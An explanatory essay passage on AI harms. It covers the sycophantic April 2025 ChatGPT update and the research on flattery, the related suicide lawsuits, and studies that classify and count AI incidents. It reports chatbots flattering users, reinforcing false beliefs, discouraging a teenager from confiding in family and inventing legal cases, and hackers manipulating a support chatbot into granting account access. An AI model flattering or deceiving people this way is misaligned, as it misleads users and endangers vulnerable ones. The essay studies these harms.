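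Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 percent wrongly predicted that the chatbot would push people further in the direction they were leaning. The likely explanation for the actual result is that even biased advice contains some information that people hadn't considered. Such information would help less in a quarrel, where the chatbot has only the user's version of events.

### Why satisfied users are poor evidence

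Flattery is hard to detect in satisfaction data because the people it affects tend to rate the chatbot well. In the experiment on real conflicts, participants preferred the version that made them less willing to apologise. The experiment's preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), also reports that participants described the flattering and the disapproving chatbot as objective about equally often. In the study by Rathje and colleagues, participants even saw flattering chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased.

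Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try their three chatbots without labels, and 54.6 percent wanted to continue with the flattering one. They usually said that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. An A/B test that counts preferences would correctly record these people as satisfied, but it would not record what they were satisfied with.

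More flattery does not always mean higher ratings, however. In their experiment, Conlon and Schwardmann found that users considered the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They suggest that existing models may already be close to the amount of validation that users like best. If so, companies have little reason to make chatbots either more or less sycophantic.

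Asking users a more specific question helps detect sycophancy. In an experiment from *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated chatbots on uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Their ratings of more and less sycophantic chatbots differed by 2.3 standard deviations, which is very large. OpenAI could therefore have learned more from its trial users by asking them whether the model agreed too readily.

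*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models conversations in which a chatbot's agreement makes a user more confident in a false belief, which the user then repeats to the chatbot. Simulated users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic fell into this spiral much less often, but some still did. If the chatbot flattered them too much, they quickly noticed and became sceptical. By that logic, the absurd praise of April 2025 may have been less dangerous than milder flattery that drew no complaints.

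### The version OpenAI restored, and its successors

The version that replaced HH, a late-March update called GG, was also sycophantic. Altman wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering and annoying, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Withdrawing HH ended the most obvious flattery, but hundreds of millions of people kept using a model that the company knew was sycophantic.

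OpenAI promised to change how it tests updates. It said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process, let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good, and give more weight to expert testers. It also planned to try some updates on volunteers first.

In August 2025 GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default model. It was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. But some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI estimated around then that 0.15 percent of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would be 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users.

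By October the company was giving way to these users. Altman said OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems, and customers could now choose a friendlier personality. The same month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. He declared a "Code Orange" and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5 percent before the end of the year. OpenAI says it aims for "healthy engagement" and that people come back because ChatGPT is useful. Nobody can tell whether that is true from the number of returning users. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though this may be because lonely people used it more.

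Later models still flatter. Naveed and Fain tested GPT-5.4-mini in 2026 on questions with two possible answers, after telling it which one the user favoured. A neutral model would agree about half the time, but this one agreed in 72 to 80 percent of cases. They also gave it factual questions and then argued for a wrong answer. By the end, 59.6 percent of its answers were correct, compared with 81.9 percent when it was instructed to put accuracy before agreement. The instructions made no real difference to its score on ordinary knowledge questions, so the improvement came from abandoning fewer correct answers rather than from better knowledge.

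Users liked the more accurate version less. In a study of 200 people who discussed policy questions, average satisfaction was 3.76 out of 5 for that version and 4.41 for the default one. Two versions instructed to flatter scored no higher than the default. Naveed and Fain can't say whether people disliked the disagreement itself or the way the chatbot expressed it. The difference matters to a company because tone is much easier to fix. Their figures come from one small model. Conlon and Schwardmann compared 54 models from eight companies and saw no clear trend in sycophancy over time, so OpenAI's improvement with GPT-5 doesn't seem to be part of a general decline.

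### The lawsuits

Much of the litigation concerns GPT-4o in general rather than the few days of the April update. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and died the following month. ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. His parents sued in August, and OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. Digitalic's *Sycophancy* (2026) described the case as the one that brings chatbot sycophancy before a jury.

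On 6 November 2025 lawyers filed seven more suits for six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The lawyers allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative (*Let's Remember Who Did What*, a Japanese website, summarising an Associated Press story). In a case from July 2026, a man with bipolar disorder alleges that the model encouraged his manic thinking (Carroll, 2026, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*).

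On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states, including Arizona and Nebraska, also sued OpenAI in separate but coordinated cases. Many of their claims resemble those that Meta had just settled, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* describes the suits as a challenge to how ChatGPT earns users' trust, responds to vulnerable people and protects children.

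Causation will be hard to prove in many of these cases. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so some would have had a crisis anyway, and a collection of cases can't show how many. The experiments don't settle this either, because researchers can't ethically expose people in danger to a chatbot that agrees with them. However, the text of a conversation can be strong evidence about one person, stronger than the evidence London's coroners had when they considered late ambulances.

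### Whether pleasing users was the intended function

There is some reason to think the flattery in the April update wasn't a side-effect, because ChatGPT was supposed to please people and the update did this too well. OpenAI deliberately added users' approval to the training, chose the version that users liked most, and treated how often people returned as an important measure of success. Some users also welcomed the flattery. In online discussions collected for *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), some people described ChatGPT's validation as a form of therapy, while others complained that praise for everything made its feedback meaningless.

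But approval was one signal among several, and OpenAI's stated goal was for ChatGPT to help people "explore ideas, make decisions, or envision possibilities". A chatbot that would praise any café can't help someone decide whether to open a soggy cereal café. The Model Spec, the nearest thing to a specification for the whole product, discouraged sycophancy. The reward signals gave too much weight to approval, which was supposed to indicate good answers. The Durham mine managers made the same mistake when they paid for yards and tons, and engagement ranking has the same weakness.

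The public complaints and the two experiments in which extra flattery failed to raise ratings also count against the phrase "doing its job too well", which implies that more flattery would please people more. Even if pleasing users had been ChatGPT's only function, it would not follow that OpenAI intended them to become more certain of their politics or less satisfied with their friends. Those would still be side-effects, just as exhaust fumes are a side-effect of a car that drives perfectly.

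The reply is more persuasive about OpenAI's later decision to restore GG. Before the launch, the flattery was foreseeable but ignored, since the company had discussed the risk and had no test for it. By the time OpenAI restored GG, Altman had publicly said that recent updates were too sycophantic. The company still didn't want the flattery, but accepted it to get better mathematics, science and coding.

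## What studies of many incidents show

London's ambulance dispatch, Robodebt and the flattering ChatGPT update each got a long investigation, which few failures do. Such investigations can explain how an outcome came about, but not how often similar outcomes occur. To study frequency, researchers use public incident databases. Two of them, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, have human editors. A third, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), automatically groups news reports. Airlines have had to report accidents for decades, but AI companies rarely have to disclose theirs publicly, so all three databases depend on what journalists, researchers and campaigners find out.

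### Sorting incidents by what went wrong

Raji, Kumar and colleagues argue in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) that even critics of AI too often assume it works. For example, fairness researchers often try to balance fairness against accuracy, which presumes that the system was accurate to begin with. Guidelines on "trustworthy" AI tend to focus on how to win people's trust and include little about whether a product deserves it.

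To challenge this assumption, Raji and colleagues reviewed more than 800 cases in the AIAAIC repository. They kept 283, from 2012 to 2021, in which the product supposedly used AI or data and the harm came from a failure of the technology. They sorted the failures into four classes.

| Class | What goes wrong | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Impossible tasks | The data cannot support the prediction, or the necessary data do not exist | Judging from a face whether someone is a criminal |
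| Engineering failures | Poor design, poor implementation or a missing safety feature | A smoke alarm that people could switch off by accident with a wave of the hand |
| Failures after deployment | New conditions, attacks or unplanned uses | Las Vegas police using unsuitable photos in almost half of their face searches |
| Communication failures | The seller overstates or misrepresents what the product can do | "AI" bookkeeping that was mostly the work of human accountants |

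One of the engineering failures began with cheating in English exams that foreign students took for British visas. The testing company used voice recognition to find people who had sent somebody else to sit the exam. It classified 58 percent of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39 percent as questionable, which left only 3 percent above suspicion. The Home Office had nobody who could check these results but began cancelling visas anyway.

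Raji and colleagues considered several definitions of a working product and found problems with each. "Fit for its intended use" doesn't help when the intended use is impossible. A product can do what its seller claims and still not solve the buyer's problem. If working meant "meeting everyone's expectations", every ethical complaint would count as a malfunction. They therefore classified failures without settling on a definition, and their classes include much more than faulty code. For instance, they count the lack of a proper appeals process as a missing safety feature, so an algorithm that wrongly cuts off someone's benefits can be defective partly because of how an office handles complaints.

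*A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) focuses more narrowly on technical causes. It records what each system was for, how it worked and why it failed. The system's purpose is usually obvious from the news. To determine how it worked and why it failed, an expert looks up earlier incidents involving systems with the same goal, considers how engineers usually build such systems, and makes an informed guess. Each label is marked "known" or "potential".

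In the first 41 incidents that Pittaras and McGregor labelled, 51 percent of the labels were only potential. They were right to show this, because a database that listed a single cause for every incident would look more certain but be less reliable. However, experts who consult earlier guesses when making new ones can spread a mistake. The method also leaves out organisational causes, which Pittaras and McGregor planned to add later. An expert who coded Robodebt this way could record the averaging of income but not the legal advice that officials kept from Cabinet.

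The stated purpose of a system can also be a guess. The AI Incident Database describes a method, developed by the company Trustible, in which software writes a plausible statement of intended use for each past incident, as if before the system went live. These statements help a company find incidents that resemble its own plans, but they are not evidence of what the designers intended.

### Sorting incidents by the kind of harm

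A patient who misses out on extra care may not mind whether the cause was a bug, a bad proxy or a false claim by the seller. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, start from the harm instead. They reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and grouped the harms into five kinds:

- **Representational:** a system reinforces demeaning or stereotyped beliefs about a group, as when searches for names common among Black Americans brought up more advertisements mentioning arrests.
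- **Allocative:** people lose money or opportunities. The health-care risk score and the skewed job advertisements both belong here.
- **Quality of service:** a product works worse for some people, like the exam software that often failed to detect dark-skinned faces.
- **Interpersonal:** technology damages relations between people, for example by making it easier to stalk or harass someone.
- **Social system:** the harm is to society's institutions or to the information that everyone shares. If ranking by engagement makes a country's politics nastier, that is a harm of this kind.

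Sorting incidents by the harm they cause serves a different purpose from sorting them by technical failure. A false match by a face recogniser and a correct prediction of medical costs can both cause allocative harm by depriving someone of something they need, but an engineer would have to fix them in completely different ways. Shelby and colleagues point out that lists of technical failures, in turn, are often little help in working out who will get hurt.

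Their five kinds of harm reflect what researchers have written about, which may differ from which harms happen most often. They searched mainly academic literature, most of it from a Western point of view, and warn that any list of harms can distract people from harms that aren't on it.

### What designers leave out

In 2019 Andrew Selbst, a legal scholar who later worked with Raji, and several colleagues described five traps for people who try to make software fair. All of them come from abstraction, the programmer's habit of hiding details in order to make a problem manageable. Most of them have already appeared in other forms:

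- The *framing* trap is to examine only the software and ignore what people do with its output.
- The *portability* trap is to reuse in one place a solution made for another, as when programmers took their own country's meaning of "Miss" and applied it to passengers in Birmingham.
- The *formalism* trap is to suppose that a formula can capture everything that a word like "fairness" means. Meta's measure of variance, for example, counts showings instead of people.
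- The *ripple effect* trap is to forget that people will change their behaviour once the technology arrives.
- The *solutionism* trap is to overlook the possibility that the best solution involves no new technology.

Two sensible measures can also work against each other. *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness* (Dolata, Feuerriegel and Schwabe, 2021), a review of 310 articles, gives the example of laws that forbid organisations to collect the data on race or sex that many techniques for preventing discrimination need. Facebook's rule against aiming job advertisements at one sex similarly stopped the careers website from correcting its skewed audience.

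Abstraction is unavoidable, because nobody could design a system for an employment office while considering every detail of the office. In *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, de Troya, Kernahan and colleagues (2025) therefore try to separate harmless simplifications from harmful ones. They define a misabstraction as a representation that omits critical information about its setting and causes problems when it is used there. Robodebt's annual income figure would qualify, because it omitted when people had earned the money.

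They tested the idea on a system that did not yet exist. The Dutch public employment service had invited companies to bid for software that would match jobseekers' skills to vacancies. de Troya and colleagues read the six documents that set out the requirements and found an important omission at each of four levels:

1. In the requirements for the algorithm, there was no measure of how good its matches had to be. A supplier could comply and deliver useless recommendations, or ones that worked well only for some groups.
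2. Caseworkers could send the supplier feedback on the matches, but it was unclear whether they would be able to see why the software had suggested them.
3. Jobseekers had no way to complain about the system itself.
4. The documents discussed privacy law in detail but did not mention discrimination law.

The omissions could reinforce each other. If caseworkers can't tell why a match is bad, they may send no feedback, and the developers may take their silence to mean that everything is fine.

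This analysis has the advantage of coming before any harm, when the employment service could still change the documents, but this also means that nobody yet knows whether the predicted problems would occur. The service has to obey discrimination law whether or not a tender mentions it, and it may already have had a complaints office. A fair test would compare the list with what goes wrong once such a system is running, and with what goes wrong in systems whose tenders had no such gaps.

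### Generative AI and deliberate misuse

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, counted failures as well as classifying them. From the two edited databases, they took 499 incidents in which software that produces text, images, sound or video was at fault. Two of the researchers coded the incidents by hand, noting who suffered the harm and every "sociotechnical failure mode" that contributed. The term covers technical failures and failures by a system's makers, its users and the institutions around it. The five most common of the fourteen modes they found are listed below. An incident can count in more than one row.

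| Failure mode | Incidents |
| --- | --- |
| Malicious use, such as fraud or fake pornography | 198 |
| Problematic collection and use of data | 86 |
| Undisclosed or unwelcome use, such as passing off AI work as human | 80 |
| Hallucination, in which the system states falsehoods as facts | 56 |
| Failure to meet ordinary expectations, for example by producing gibberish | 36 |

In 301 of the 499 incidents, the way people used the system contributed to the harm. Failures in development and testing contributed to only 118. Most of the incidents hurt people who had not been using the system, such as the subjects of fake videos, so the harm was an externality. Several magazines received so many poor AI-written stories that they closed their online submissions, which affected human writers too. The researchers had not found this kind of harm in earlier lists, so they added it.

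Sometimes it took two failures to cause harm. When lawyers submitted invented cases to a court, a chatbot had made up the cases and the lawyers had not checked them. Li and colleagues coded both failures, which is better than having to blame only the chatbot or the lawyers.

Li and colleagues' results differ sharply from those of Velázquez and colleagues, who analysed 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds and found that most of the harm fell on users and was not malicious. Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to generative AI. This is plausible, since generative AI is more useful for blackmail than, say, a risk score, but the two teams also worked differently. Velázquez and colleagues had language models classify their incidents, and Li and colleagues assumed the worst when they didn't know the outcome. For example, when a chatbot had persuaded someone to have their dog put down, they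 coded the case as though the decision had been wrong.

### The harms that companies tell investors about

Companies listed in the United States must disclose any risk that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, used this rule to find out which AI harms become a concern for the companies that make or use AI. They collected 9,001 incidents from the three databases, dating from January 2016 to September 2026, and 18,229 filings by 328 companies. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had made an annual filing beforehand and another regular filing afterwards. The researchers then checked whether the filings mentioned the type of risk that had occurred, from a list of 24 types.

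In half of the 1,901 incidents, the company did not mention that type of risk before or after the incident. The share depended heavily on the kind of harm. "System failures" here are false information, unreliable behaviour and attacks on the AI system. "Social system harms", a term from Shelby and colleagues, are large-scale disinformation and surveillance, damage to shared sources of information, and concentration of power. The last two rows show the results under looser definitions of a match.

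| | System failures | Social system harms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matched incidents | 796 | 169 |
| Company disclosed the same type of risk (24 types) | 67% | 2% |
| Company disclosed a risk in the same broad area (7 areas) | 67% | 42% |
| Company disclosed any harm from AI | 80% | 67% |

The figure of 2 percent therefore depends on using fine categories. With broad categories, a warning that a chatbot may be inaccurate counts as a warning about damage to a country's news media. Allmendinger and colleagues reasonably consider that too lenient. In one incident from November 2024, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 percent, which a warning about inaccurate chatbots would not have helped anyone foresee.

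Differences in how much companies disclose do not fully explain the gap. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had disclosed the relevant risk before 66 percent of its system failures and none of its social system harms. For Microsoft, the figures were 60 percent and zero. When the researchers randomly shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within a year, they got 54 percent for system failures and 29 percent for social system harms. The actual figures across all companies were 62 and 1 percent.

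Allmendinger and colleagues think the explanation is financial. People whom a company discriminates against or spies on can sue it, and companies disclosed those risks in somewhat under half of such incidents. Harm to the public rarely gives any one person grounds to sue. If this is right, the filings record the harms that cost the company money and omit the externalities. However, the researchers could see only what companies disclosed, not what the incidents cost them, so they cannot rule out that some companies left out real costs.

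Even the 67 percent figure is weak evidence of candour, because a filing counts as a match if it contains a general sentence such as Microsoft's "AI algorithms may be flawed". Companies themselves reported fewer than 2 percent of the incidents. Amazon had disclosed the relevant risk in only 8 of its 150 incidents. In December 2018 a machine in one of its warehouses punctured a can of bear repellent and put 24 workers in hospital, but Amazon's filings in February 2018 and February 2019 mentioned no harm from AI. An accident that serious may still be too small to matter to investors in a company of Amazon's size.

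### Harm within the intended purpose

The codebook that Allmendinger and colleagues published with their data includes a question about intended function. The coder writes down what the provider presents the system as being for, then looks at the use that led to the harm. The coder records "within purpose" if someone was using the system for that purpose, even if the harm came from an error or a biased design, and "misuse" if the use conflicted with that purpose, even if the software worked perfectly. In April 2026, for example, hackers talked Meta's support chatbot into giving them access to other people's Instagram accounts, which counts as misuse by a third party under these rules.

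The paper does not give totals for the two categories. The nearest figure is for a group of risk types called "malicious actors and misuse", which makes up 43 percent of all 9,001 incidents but only 8 percent of the matched ones. The share drops because swindlers do not file reports with financial regulators, and because nobody named a company for many of these incidents. The 43 percent is only a rough guide to misuse because the group includes mass surveillance, and a government that uses a surveillance system to watch everyone may be using it as its makers intended.

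The totals also would not separate broken products from working ones, because a car that misreads the road and a news feed that successfully keeps people angry would both count as within purpose.

### What the counts leave out

All of these figures depend on press coverage. Fake videos of celebrities tend to attract reporters, while students and employees who secretly use a chatbot have good reason to hide it. Large companies in English-speaking countries get more attention than small ones elsewhere. The figures also depend on the choice of database. Li and colleagues left out the OECD's monitor because nobody checks its entries by hand. The later study took 6,129 of its 9,001 incidents from that monitor, after a language model had screened them.

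The databases don't record how often people use a system without harm. Suppose one tool causes ten incidents in a million uses and another causes five in ten thousand. The first has twice as many entries, but the second is 50 times as likely to cause an incident each time it is used. A rise in recorded incidents from year to year may mean that AI has become more dangerous, or only that more people use it or write about it.

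An entry also doesn't indicate scale. Allmendinger and colleagues follow the AI Incident Database and count one harmful event or continuing episode as one incident. Robodebt, with its hundreds of thousands of debts, would therefore count as one incident, as would the single message in which Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die.

Coding thousands of incidents by hand would take years, so Allmendinger and colleagues used two of Anthropic's language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The main model scored 0.92 against a human coder on 100 incidents. The two models agreed well on the type of risk (0.88 to 0.90) and less well on where the harm arose (0.73 to 0.80). These are good results, and the models had to support every label with a quotation. But two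 models from one company may share the same mistakes, and only the comparison with the human coder guards against that. Even a careful coder can also mislabel an incident if the newspaper story is wrong.

Slow harms are the hardest to count. Li and colleagues point out that an incident is by definition an event, so the gradual loss of a skill, or of illustrators' livelihoods, may never count as one. A woman who did not see an advertisement for a career in science had nothing to report. Such harms mostly enter the databases when somebody publishes an audit. One entry records that speech recognition from five large companies got 35 percent of Black speakers' words wrong and 19 percent of White speakers'. The entry is dated 23 March 2020, although the disparity presumably existed before and after that day. The number of such entries therefore partly reflects how many researchers looked for these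 harms.

### Mostly broken, or working and harmful?

Raji and colleagues would start any inquiry by asking whether the product works. People have to weigh its benefits against its harms only if it does, because a product that doesn't work should not be on sale. This approach also has legal advantages, because the US Federal Trade Commission can act against a misleading claim about a product without proving that the seller meant to deceive anyone. That is much easier than proving that a working product is unjust.

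Their 283 cases can't show that most harmful products are broken, because they selected cases in which the technology had failed. The matched incidents in the disclosure study offer some independent support. In 58 percent of them, the harm first arose in the system's own output or behaviour, rather than in how people used it or in its wider effects on society. But that figure includes biased output from systems that met their specifications, and the matching had removed most of the deliberate misuse.

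Generative AI has weakened the case further. In 2022 Raji and colleagues thought that people worried about realistic AI-made disinformation paid too little attention to language models' limits. By 2025 malicious use was the most common failure mode in Li and colleagues' data, and most of it involved fakes that worked as their makers intended.

Part of the disagreement is about words. Raji and colleagues' examples of products that do not work include a hospital algorithm that put healthier patients ahead of sicker ones. This is evidently the risk score that Obermeyer and colleagues audited, which predicted bills well but did not work as a way of finding sick people.

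It is more useful to ask whether the harm would have been smaller if the product had been better at its specified task. A more accurate face recognition system would probably have spared Robert Williams, whom American police wrongly arrested after a false match. The risk score predicted costs, and more accurate predictions would not have helped the patients it passed over. A better image generator makes fake pornography more convincing. As AI improves, we would expect fewer harms like the wrongful arrest, no change in harms like those from the risk score, and more harms like the fake pornography.

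By this test, neither side is right about algorithms in general. But Raji and colleagues are right that it makes sense to check first whether a product works. For example, a Michigan system called MIDAS falsely accused more than 20,000 people of unemployment fraud, and one of them, Brian Russell, had to declare bankruptcy. People could object to that without a theory of side-effects. Coders could add the question about a better product to their codebooks, but for many incidents the press reports probably wouldn't include enough detail for them to answer it.
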